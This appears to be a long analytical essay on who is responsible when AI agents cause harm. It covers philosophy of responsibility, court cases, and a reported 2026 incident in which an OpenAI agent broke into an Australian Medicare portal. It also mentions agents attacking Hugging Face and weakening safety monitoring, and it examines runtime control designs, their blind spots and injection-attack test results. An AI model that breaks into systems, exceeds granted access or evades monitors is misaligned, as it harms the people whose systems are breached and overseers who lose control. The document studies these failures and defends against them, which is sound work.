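The word "responsible" has several meanings. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, and being liable to punishment or damages. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a board or a parliament. The forum can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences.

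| Sense | Who or what it picks out in the Marlow payment |
|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | The fraudster's email, the agent's edit, and the decision to let the agent edit the supplier file |
| Being responsible for a task | The two clerks, whose job is to confirm new bank details, and the assistant, whose job is to clear overdue invoices |
| Having to explain and answer for it | The finance manager, who accepted the agent for use and reports to the board |
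| Being legally liable | The company, which still owes Marlow £8,400 |

The clerks were responsible for confirming bank details but did not cause the loss, because nobody told them about the change. The company owes the money even if none of its staff did anything wrong, since paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt. That could change if Marlow's own conduct led the company to pay the wrong account.

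An AI agent can cause harm and write an explanation when asked, but it has no money to pay damages and no job to lose. A company that blames the agent has therefore not identified anyone who will answer for the harm.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. The invoice agent's action also had many contributors. One company trained the model and another built the agent around it. A developer connected the tool that edits the supplier file, the finance manager accepted the agent after a trial, and the assistant gave it a vague request.

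Thompson argued for judging each person separately, by whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance is a poor excuse for an official who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because they may not have known what was happening or may have been unable to stop it, and blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the people who caused the harm like those who objected.

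This method gives fairly clear answers for the invoice agent. The developer and the finance manager could have found out about the phone-call rule before they gave the agent a tool that bypassed it. The assistant may not have known that the agent could edit bank details. But an investigator needs a record of who asked for the tool and who agreed to it to reach these judgements.

The method may also leave some of the harm unexplained. If the model company tested carefully, the developer followed a specification and the manager ran a sensible trial, each may have made only a small mistake, or none. Helen Nissenbaum, who applied Thompson's argument to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), warned that people also use the computer as a scapegoat. Blaming the computer sounds more convincing when it did choose the steps.

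### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that for some machines there is nobody to blame however good the records are. The argument concerns machines that go on learning while people use them:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on what it has experienced since it left the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict it, even in principle.
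3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does, and the machine can't be responsible either.

Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, and so would have to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

Most office agents today do not retrain their models while they work, but they fit the second premise fairly well because their actions depend on what they read. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would open that email that morning and copy the number from it.

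The first premise is weak because it requires control over each action, and people are often responsible because they controlled which actions were possible. A dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite but can keep it on a lead. Similarly, the company could not predict the agent's edit, but it could have withheld the permission to make it. Its phone-call rule shows that it already expected false bank details.

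So there is no gap in Marlow's case. A gap could still open where an agent causes a kind of harm that its operator had no reason to expect, or that no practical limit would have prevented. Those cases are much fewer than Matthias had in mind, and they become fewer still as companies publish their incidents, because operators then have reason to expect the kinds of failure that others have reported.

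### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility for a failure is unclear, organisations may blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to land on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that the operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

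One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the instruments had misled them. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over in confusing conditions, and automation had given them few chances to practise the skills they needed.

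For the invoice agent, the crumple zone would be a clerk who approved the £8,400 payment. The altered supplier file would have misled the clerk, but a hurried investigation could easily stop at the name on the approval. Reviewers who receive more requests than they can read are in the same position.

Elish's cases show how this happens, but not how often. Sometimes the nearest person is at fault. A clerk who dismisses a warning that the account is unconfirmed has both the information and the power to stop the payment. Amazon blamed "user error" for the disruption involving its Kiro agent, and the engineer did contribute by letting the agent work with a broad role. But someone else may have designed that role and decided that the system would accept a deletion without a second approval. An investigator can test for a crumple zone by checking what the operator could see, how long they had,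 and whether a refusal would have stopped the action.

### Whether deploying an agent means choosing its risks

A common reply to all three arguments is that whoever chose to deploy the agent chose the risk. The company knew that agents make mistakes, expected to save money by using one, and could have kept the scheduled payment job. It seems fair for the company to pay when the agent goes wrong.

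This rule is convincing as a way to decide who bears the cost. Marlow had no say in whether its customer used an agent, and a customer who has to pay has a reason to limit what the agent can do. The rule does not depend on anyone being at fault, so it works even where Matthias's responsibility gap exists.

It is less convincing as a rule about blame, which depends on what the deployer could have known and done. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

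$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose one in 500 emails about new bank details is fraudulent, and a phone call to check costs £5 in staff time. For an £8,400 payment, the expected loss without a call is £16.80. That is more than the call costs, so leaving it out is negligent even if nobody could predict which email would be fraudulent.

The calculation is much harder when the deployer can't estimate $P$. A company that rents an agent knows less about its weaknesses than the supplier does, and if the supplier later replaces the model, the company is running one it never chose. Several people may also have shared the decision to deploy, with one approving the budget, another the tools and a third the trial. The reply identifies the right organisation to pay a victim, but that organisation still has to work out which of its staff or suppliers should have acted differently.

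### What courts and legislatures have decided

Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that deny responsibility for their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 in damages, interest and fees.

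The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to software that moves money.

California has put a similar principle into a statute, AB 316, which has been in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, and defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how far others were at fault. A supplier could argue, for example, that its customer gave the agent a permission it should never have had.

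The law of agents and principals determines when one party is bound by what another does on its behalf. An employer is normally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but may escape liability if an employee was pursuing some purpose of their own. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. On that view, a company can't use that defense for the actions of its invoice agent. Most American states also have a statute under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

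Treating software as an instrument works less well when a case depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price, and one side wanted to cancel the trades as a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer had known when writing the programs, because they were deterministic and did only what the code required. In the invoice agent's case, a court would find that no programmer knew about the bank details, because no programmer made that decision.

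Suppliers may sometimes be liable directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against applicants on grounds such as age and race. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that the company itself had acted as the employers' legal agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting candidates. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable.

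A 2026 ruling concerned whether a user's permission is enough to authorise an agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. In March a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding strong evidence that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed.

| Party | Fairly well settled | Still open |
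|---|---|---|
| Model developer | In California, it can't use the AI's autonomy as a defence | Whether it should have foreseen a harm that came about through other companies' tools and settings |
| Supplier of the agent | The same, and it may sometimes count as its customer's legal agent | How it shares a loss with a customer who chose the permissions |
| Deployer | It can't treat its software as a separate entity that answers for itself | What counts as reasonable care when an agent fails only occasionally |
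| User | A user's permission may not be enough to let an agent into another company's system | Whether a vague request makes the user answerable for steps the agent chose |

The settled part is enough for Marlow, because the company owes Marlow the money. The company's attempt to recover that money from its supplier would fall almost entirely in the right-hand column.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

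In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the government agency that administers the Medicare health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The agent then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures.

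The agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records or personal information.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds some of the later dates in this timeline:

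| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and notify the Australian Signals Directorate |
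| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the breach. It took about 55 days to document what its agent had done, and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period. During the second, OpenAI knew what had happened but waited while it prepared a fuller account, a decision it later acknowledged was wrong.

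The causes are reasonably clear. OpenAI gave an agent internet access and a research task, the agent chose to break in, and a flaw in the portal let it in. OpenAI was responsible for containing its agent, and Services Australia for securing its website. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered for the company in public. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, after chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. This was accountability by Bovens's definition, since a forum questioned a senior executive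 about the company's conduct, but the inquiry could not impose a penalty.

Nobody has been held legally liable for the Medicare breach. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), named unauthorised access to restricted data as one relevant offence, but called AI agents "a poor fit" for it. An agent can't legally have intentions or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the people or company behind it had them, which is very difficult if they neither directed nor foresaw the act. The Guardian has reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

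This case is closer to Matthias's gap than the Marlow payment is, though the gap is in criminal law and not necessarily in morality. OpenAI may not have expected an agent researching medical spending to attack a government website, but it chose to combine reduced safeguards with internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company acknowledged that there were early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways before its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. The statement does not establish whether OpenAI had seen those signs by 18 June.

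Australia is considering an offence that would not require prosecutors to prove intent. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit it if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then focus on monitoring and isolation. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Much would depend on what counts as reasonable. The proposal also covers developers, so it would not obviously apply to a company that misused somebody else's agent.

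### Duties to report

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure of the breach inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify and respond to a novel incident of this kind.

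The review recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also suggested legal protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, which could encourage early disclosure. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

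A deadline that runs from discovery could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 55, because a company can't report what it has not noticed. Such a deadline might even reward a company for not looking too hard. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor. The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

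### Contracts with suppliers

A company that uses someone else's agent can require prompt notice by contract. IMDA advises organisations to clarify how they and outside parties divide obligations, particularly for security, performance guarantees and data protection. It also recommends asking suppliers for features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a supplier won't provide them, the organisation should consider another product or restrict the agent's access to sensitive data.

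A company that can't show what the agent did will struggle to prove that the supplier broke the contract, so the logs may matter more than the supplier's promises. Suppliers also commonly limit what they will pay. If the contract for the invoice agent capped damages at a year's fees of £6,000, the company would lose at least £2,400 on Marlow's payment even if the supplier accepted all the blame. The contract would make no difference to Marlow, which was not a party to it. Contracts can move the cost of a failure between companies, but IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do.

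### A named owner for each agent

Companies usually address the problem of many hands internally by naming one accountable person. The Australian government guidance *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to appoint a named executive accountable for risks from malicious actors using AI and from the organisation's own use of it. The Medicare breach fits neither category well, because the agent belonged to an outside company that meant no harm. Services Australia's accountable official for AI is a general manager who oversees its own high-risk uses. An official with that remit would have had no obvious reason to watch for another organisation's agent.

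PwC Singapore divides the work more finely. IMDA's case study describes four roles for the agents that draft sections of the firm's internal reports:

- The use case owner confirms that the agents serve a legitimate business need, and remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee them.
- The technology risk team assesses risks and advises on controls, including access rights.
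- The AI Factory, the team that built the system, writes the prompts, chooses the model, sets the guardrails and monitors for changes.
- The people who use the drafts check and approve them before anyone relies on them.

This division of responsibility answers several questions that would otherwise stay open when many people contribute to the work. The AI Factory is responsible for noticing if a model update makes the drafts worse, and the reviewer is responsible for catching wrong figures before they reach a final report. The case study reports no failures or tests, so there is no evidence of how the division works when something goes wrong.

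It also makes the owner accountable for the use of a system that another team monitors and can change. This probably matters little for first drafts, because a specialist reads every one before anyone uses it. If the company used the same arrangement for its invoice agent, the finance manager would be the owner, but the IT department would receive the alerts. The agent could edit bank details for a month before the finance manager heard about it.

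### Owners who cannot watch or stop the agent

A finance manager who is the named owner of an AI agent but has no technical control over it can still answer questions about it. Government ministers answer to parliament for departments whose daily work they never see, which is useful because parliament knows whom to question. A manager who expects to face the board also has a reason to demand better alerts. The named owner is therefore accountable in one sense, provided that they can get the facts and that the people with technical control must respond to the owner.

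That manager may not deserve blame for the payment, however. By Thompson's test, someone who could neither know about the edit nor prevent it has an excuse, unless they accepted the role knowing that they lacked the means to do it. Whoever withheld those means deserves stronger criticism. If the company dismisses the manager but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, the manager has served as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

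The remedy is to give the owner specific powers. The finance manager should receive an alert whenever the agent tries to change a supplier's bank details, and should be able to suspend the agent's account without waiting for the IT department. Widening the agent's permissions or restarting it after a suspension should require the manager's agreement. If the manager asks for a control and a senior executive refuses, the company should record the refusal and the executive's name, because the executive has accepted that part of the risk.

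A company can test the arrangement with a drill in which the agent attempts a forbidden edit in a copy of the supplier file at a time the manager does not expect. The company then measures how long the manager takes to learn of the attempt and stop the agent. If the alert takes two days to arrive and payments go out at six each evening, the manager can only explain a loss to the board after it has happened.

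## Checking each action against rules, history and evidence

To prevent a loss rather than just explain it afterwards, a company has to check an agent's action before it happens. Two papers from 2026 propose different designs for runtime controls, which are checks that apply while an agent is working. In the first design, a program judges each action by what the agent has already done in the run. In the second, the agent can't carry out high-risk actions itself, and a separate program does so only after independent sources have signed statements that the required conditions hold.

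### Rules that take account of earlier steps

Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy engine, a program outside the agent that receives each action the agent wants to take and decides whether it may go ahead. The engine applies a set of rules, and each rule is a function

$$\pi(A, P, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0, 1]$$

whose output is the probability that the action would break the rule. It has four inputs:

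- $A$ is the agent, with its registered details, such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- $P$ is the partial path, meaning the steps the agent has taken so far in this run, with their inputs and outputs.
- $s^*$ is the proposed action. The engine knows its type and its input but not its result, because it hasn't happened yet.
- $\Sigma$ is a set of facts shared across all the company's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

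For the invoice agent, one rule might give a score of 1 to any change of bank details if the path contains no confirmation from a clerk, and 0 otherwise. When the agent tries to replace Marlow's account number, its path contains only an invoice and an email, so the score is 1 and the engine blocks the edit. Rules about an information barrier between two agents also need $\Sigma$, because neither agent's own path contains the whole history.

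Each rule must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the stored inputs can recompute the engine's decision exactly, even if the agent's behavior varies. For most rules, the engine doesn't have to reread the agent's whole path at each step. It can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far.

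Ordinary access control is a special case of this function:

$$\pi_{\text{access}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the action's type is on } A\text{'s list of permitted types} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Checking an action against a list leaves out the path, the shared facts and even the details of the action. If the list includes editing the supplier file, every edit scores 0, whether or not anyone has phoned the supplier.

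An instruction in the agent's prompt does not check the agent's actions. Writing "never change bank details without a phone call" makes an unverified change less likely, but nothing stops the agent if it decides to make one anyway. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured the effect of putting a policy in the prompt, using Claude Sonnet 5. In tests designed to provoke violations, the agent made forbidden tool calls in 98.5% of cases when it had not seen the policy and in 14.8% when the policy was in its prompt. It also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. An external guard, a model trained to check proposed calls, reduced the violations to 8.2%. Most of the reduction in this test therefore came from the prompt, but a violation rate of 14.8% is far too high for payments.

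### Combining the scores

Several rules may apply to the same action. Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

The symbol $\prod$ means to multiply together the terms for all the rules. Each term is the chance that the action does not break the corresponding rule, so $v$ is the chance that it breaks at least one.

Suppose an agent has read a database of pending deals and now wants to email a report to an outside consultant. One rule requires a person's approval for external emails, and scores 1 because there is no approval in the path. Another rates the data the agent has read at 3 on a sensitivity scale of 5, and scores 0.6. The combined score is

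$$v = 1 - (1 - 1)(1 - 0.6) = 1$$

The engine pauses the run and asks a manager. Once the manager's approval is in the path, the approval rule scores 0, and the combined score falls to

$$v = 1 - (1 - 0)(1 - 0.6) = 0.6$$

Approval leaves the data as sensitive as before, so if the company blocks everything above 0.5, the engine will stop an email that a manager has just approved. The company therefore has to decide whether approval should also lower the sensitivity score, which depends on whether the manager could see what the agent had read.

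The formula is exact only if the violations are independent. Suppose the legal and security teams each write a rule about the deals database, and both rules score 0.6 because of the same possible leak. The chance of a leak is still 0.6, but the formula gives $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$, so the overlapping rule makes the email look riskier than it is. Small scores also add up, so thirty rules that each score 0.02 produce a combined score of about 0.45. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of rules could block actions that no single rule would.

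Assuming independence can also make an action look too safe. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that redacts one file, merges it with another and sends the result to a supplier. The first file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, the redaction tool has a 10% chance of failing, and the second file has a 20% chance of being sensitive. If these are independent, the chance of a leak is

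$$0.09 + 0.2 - (0.09 \times 0.2) = 27.2\%$$

But the tool may fail precisely on files with sensitive data, and those failures may happen only when the second file is harmless. The chance is then $0.1 + 0.2 = 30\%$. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would allow the file under the first calculation and block it under the second.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the risk that holds whatever the correlations. For the two rules about the deals database, that limit would be 1, because two events with a probability of 0.6 could together cover every case. The method is safe but can be very cautious. On long runs that merge many files, the limit can drift towards 1 even if every starting probability is tiny, and the engine would then block almost everything.

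A more basic difficulty is justifying a number like 0.6 as a probability. For $v$ to be a probability, about 60% of the actions that score 0.6 should be violations. Checking this requires a large collection of runs that people have marked as acceptable or not, and Kaptein and colleagues say that none exists at the necessary scale. Kyvvu's engine, which their paper describes, treats its scores as indications of severity. Multiplying those scores may still rank actions usefully, but the product is not a probability.

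### A budget for violations

The engine turns the combined score into one of three decisions. It can let the action pass, pause the run to give the agent a hint or ask a person, or block the action and end the task. The company chooses the thresholds, and Kaptein and colleagues suggest choosing them to satisfy

$$\max \mathbb{E}\left[\sum u\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum v_T\right] \leq B$$

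Here $u$ is the value of a task, $v_T$ is the combined score at its last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes expected value. The sums cover the tasks of all the company's agents. $B$ is the risk budget, the expected number of violations the company will tolerate at any moment. The formula needs both halves because an engine that blocked every task would have no violations but get no work done.

Suppose the budget is 0.1 and twelve tasks are under way, ten with scores of 0.004 and two with scores of 0.03. These scores add up to 0.1, so a new task with a score of 0.05 would exceed the budget. The company must reject it or first lower some of the scores, for example by getting a person to approve an action. The framework does not determine which tasks should have priority.

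To set the budget, a risk officer has to state how much risk is acceptable, which many companies never do. But the budget counts only the last step, which is a weakness. An agent might send a risky email with a score of 0.6 and finish by saving a note in its own folder. The sensitivity rule gives 0 to any action that sends nothing outside, so the task could end with a score of 0 and use none of the budget. Adding up the risk of every action the engine allowed would be safer. The basic version also counts a misdirected £50 payment and a leaked takeover plan as one violation each, although a company could weight violations by cost.

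Kaptein and colleagues recommend running each new rule in a mode that records its scores without blocking anything, so that the company can see how much legitimate work the rule would have stopped. Where the law requires the guarantees, they consider blocking all agents the only acceptable default if the engine fails, so the engine needs a backup.

### Signed evidence before a deployment

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) lets the agent plan freely but gives a separate program, the hub, control over high-risk actions. The hub acts only on attestations, which are signed confirmations of specific facts from independent sources. The idea comes from institutions such as pharmacies, which require proof of a doctor's licence before supplying a controlled drug but don't examine the doctor's reasoning. Salfeld-Nebgen also cites the separation of duties in the Clark–Wilson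 model.

Suppose a coding agent has finished a new feature and wants to put it into production:

1. The agent declares its intent to deploy. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent takes the identifier to three services. The testing service states that all tests passed and that they covered 94.2% of the code. The code-review service states how many people approved the change and how many comments remain unresolved. The security scanner states how many serious vulnerabilities it found. Each service signs its statement, together with its own name, the identifier and an expiry time, using a private key that the agent does not have.
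3. The agent brings the three statements to the hub, which checks each signature against a key it registered earlier. It also checks that the identifiers match the request, that no statement has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two people must have approved the change, and there must be no unresolved comments and no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. If any condition fails, the hub refuses.
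5. The hub deploys the code itself or gives the agent a token that is good for this action only.
6. The hub adds the decision and the signed statements to a log that reveals tampering. An auditor can later check the signatures and apply the rule again. A signed receipt for the deployment can also serve as evidence for a later action.

The agent carries the evidence but can't forge it. If it changed a coverage figure from 74.2% to 94.2%, the signature would no longer match, and if it reused a statement from last week's deployment, the identifier would be wrong.

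In the published example, the testing service's statement includes the results but doesn't identify the version of the code it tested. Unless the hub ties the identifier to a single version, an agent could have one version tested and deploy another. A working system should put a fingerprint of the code in the request and in all three statements.

The same design would suit changes to bank details. The hub could require one statement from the phone system confirming that somebody called the number already on file, and another from a second clerk that includes the new account number. It would disregard the email in Marlow's name, however convincing, because the sender has no registered key.

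### What each design misses

| Problem | Rules on the path | Signed attestations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | If someone labels the deals database as public, reading it adds nothing to the score | An action that nobody has listed as high-risk needs no evidence |
| A false or compromised source | A tool that misreports what it did misleads the engine | A mistaken service, or a thief with its key, can produce a valid signature |
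| Facts that change after the check | The engine may not see a change made outside the agents' runs | Expiry times shorten the gap but don't close it |
| A harmful goal split into permitted steps | The engine can stop a combination if someone has written a rule for it | Each step may have perfectly good evidence |
| Code that avoids the checkpoint | A script may reach a system without passing through the engine | A script can't deploy anything without the hub's credentials, but other actions remain open to it |
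| Cost and delay | A short check at every step | Requests to several outside services for each high-risk action |

The designs complement each other, and Salfeld-Nebgen recommends combining attestations with broader runtime controls. Path rules could cover everything the invoice agent does. Requiring three signed statements would be excessive each time the agent opened an email, but worthwhile for new suppliers and changes of bank details.

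Both also depend on people writing the right rules, and neither can determine whether the agent's purpose matches what its user wanted. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not plan their steps to stay below the engine's thresholds. In March 2026 they considered this assumption reasonable but fragile. OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents had weakened safety monitoring makes it harder to rely on.

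Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working proof of concept, but neither paper measures how many attacks the checks stop, how many legitimate actions they refuse or how much time is lost. Researchers have measured these things in similar systems.

### Fewer successful attacks, less finished work

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which comes close to the engine that Kaptein and colleagues describe. FORGE records which messages, documents and approvals could have influenced each proposed action, through any number of intermediate steps, and blocks the action if a rule forbids it. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. FORGE's rules give a yes or no, which avoids the problem of combining scores.

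The researchers tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, some with planted instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model. Every version of the agent in this comparison also received repeated reminders of the user's original request:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
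| Reminders only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A short list of tools, chosen by a model for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, with rules on where each action's details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, with strict rules on information flow | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The strict rules forbid any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, so two-thirds of ordinary tasks failed. The more flexible rules check whether the user requested the action and whether its recipient came from an acceptable source. Compared with the short list of tools, the flexible rules prevented about two more successful attacks per hundred, but the agent completed 11 fewer ordinary tasks per hundred. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for payments but not for booking meeting rooms.

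Rules that block some of an agent's actions can still help it finish more tasks. In simulated customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three newer models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. The improvement came mainly from tasks in which FORGE had blocked an action. FORGE explains what was wrong when it refuses an action, so an agent that tried to cancel a booking too early could fetch the missing information and try again. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

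*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that blocking can raise task success by preventing a wrong change to the records that would have made the task impossible. However, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested its own checks on the customer-service benchmark that Palumbo and colleagues used and found no significant effect. A check can help only if the agent would otherwise have broken a rule and can recover after the refusal.

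The clearest result for approvals came from a group of agents that research the side effects of medicines. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 queries without approval. With FORGE, they made none. They reached the right answer in all 15 runs both with and without FORGE. FORGE also tied each approval to one agent's session, so an approval from an earlier session did not count.

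### Following a command past the tool call

An engine that checks tool calls can easily miss what happens inside a script. An agent with permission to run Python may write a program that copies a confidential file and uploads it, but the engine checks only the request to run Python. FORGE has this weakness because it covers only the channels its developers have connected to it. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that existing tests of such controls cover tool calls but not these indirect routes. The ActPlane system enforces rules in the operating system instead, and its advantage over other systems was greatest when the forbidden action happened in a script or a hidden file.

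*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing each command before it takes effect. The system runs the command on a temporary copy of the files, holds back any outgoing network request, and records what the command does. If the rules permit everything it did, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the request. Otherwise it discards them.

In one example, a user lets an agent upload a status report to an outside website but wants to keep an inventory file private. The agent uploads the report, overwrites it with the inventory, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the inventory's "sensitive" label was copied to the report along with its contents. The label would also carry over if the agent copied the contents through several temporary files first.

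Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two sets of coding tasks, with the same rules for both. It blocked every attack in which it could trace all the actions, but also wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. Some of these false alarms result from a deliberately cautious design. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if none did.

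The perfect score doesn't cover two kinds of attack. Tether can't follow data in detail through a database or a program that keeps running in the background, although it can block the agent from using them. It also can't detect an attack that breaks no rule about the flow of data. The invoice agent's edit could be both kinds. The supplier file is probably in a database. Writing an account number into it is a normal use of the database, and only the missing phone call makes this number wrong.

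### Changes between the check and the action

A company might suspend a supplier one second after the engine has approved a payment to it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how often such a gap causes harm. They used 16 operations on company systems, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and had another program change the records just before each operation took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as a new audit note, did not.

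A simple safeguard is to refuse the operation if the record has changed at all since the agent read it. This prevented every unsafe operation but also blocked 80% of those where the change was harmless. Rechecking the specific conditions that mattered, within the same database command that carried out the operation, took 0.19 milliseconds and prevented every unsafe operation without blocking any harmless ones.

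Checking authorisation in a separate system before each operation was less safe. When the researchers deliberately withdrew authorisation between the check and the operation, 9.1% of all operations in the test were unsafe. With random timing, the figure never exceeded 0.5%, so such accidents should be uncommon, but an attacker might be able to control the timing.

A policy engine or hub separate from the supplier system has the same gap. The safest arrangement is for the supplier system itself to check the clerks' confirmation as it saves the new account number. Someone still has to list the right conditions. When Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions did not cover, including an expired approval, the conditional check let all five through.

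The experiment also supports having the surrounding software, rather than the agent, record evidence. When the safeguard relied on the agent to report which version of a record it had read, 4.9% of operations were unsafe, because some models reported the wrong version. No operations were unsafe when the software recorded the version. The models were small, and larger ones may copy version numbers more reliably, but having the software record them adds almost no overhead.

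### False alarms and delay

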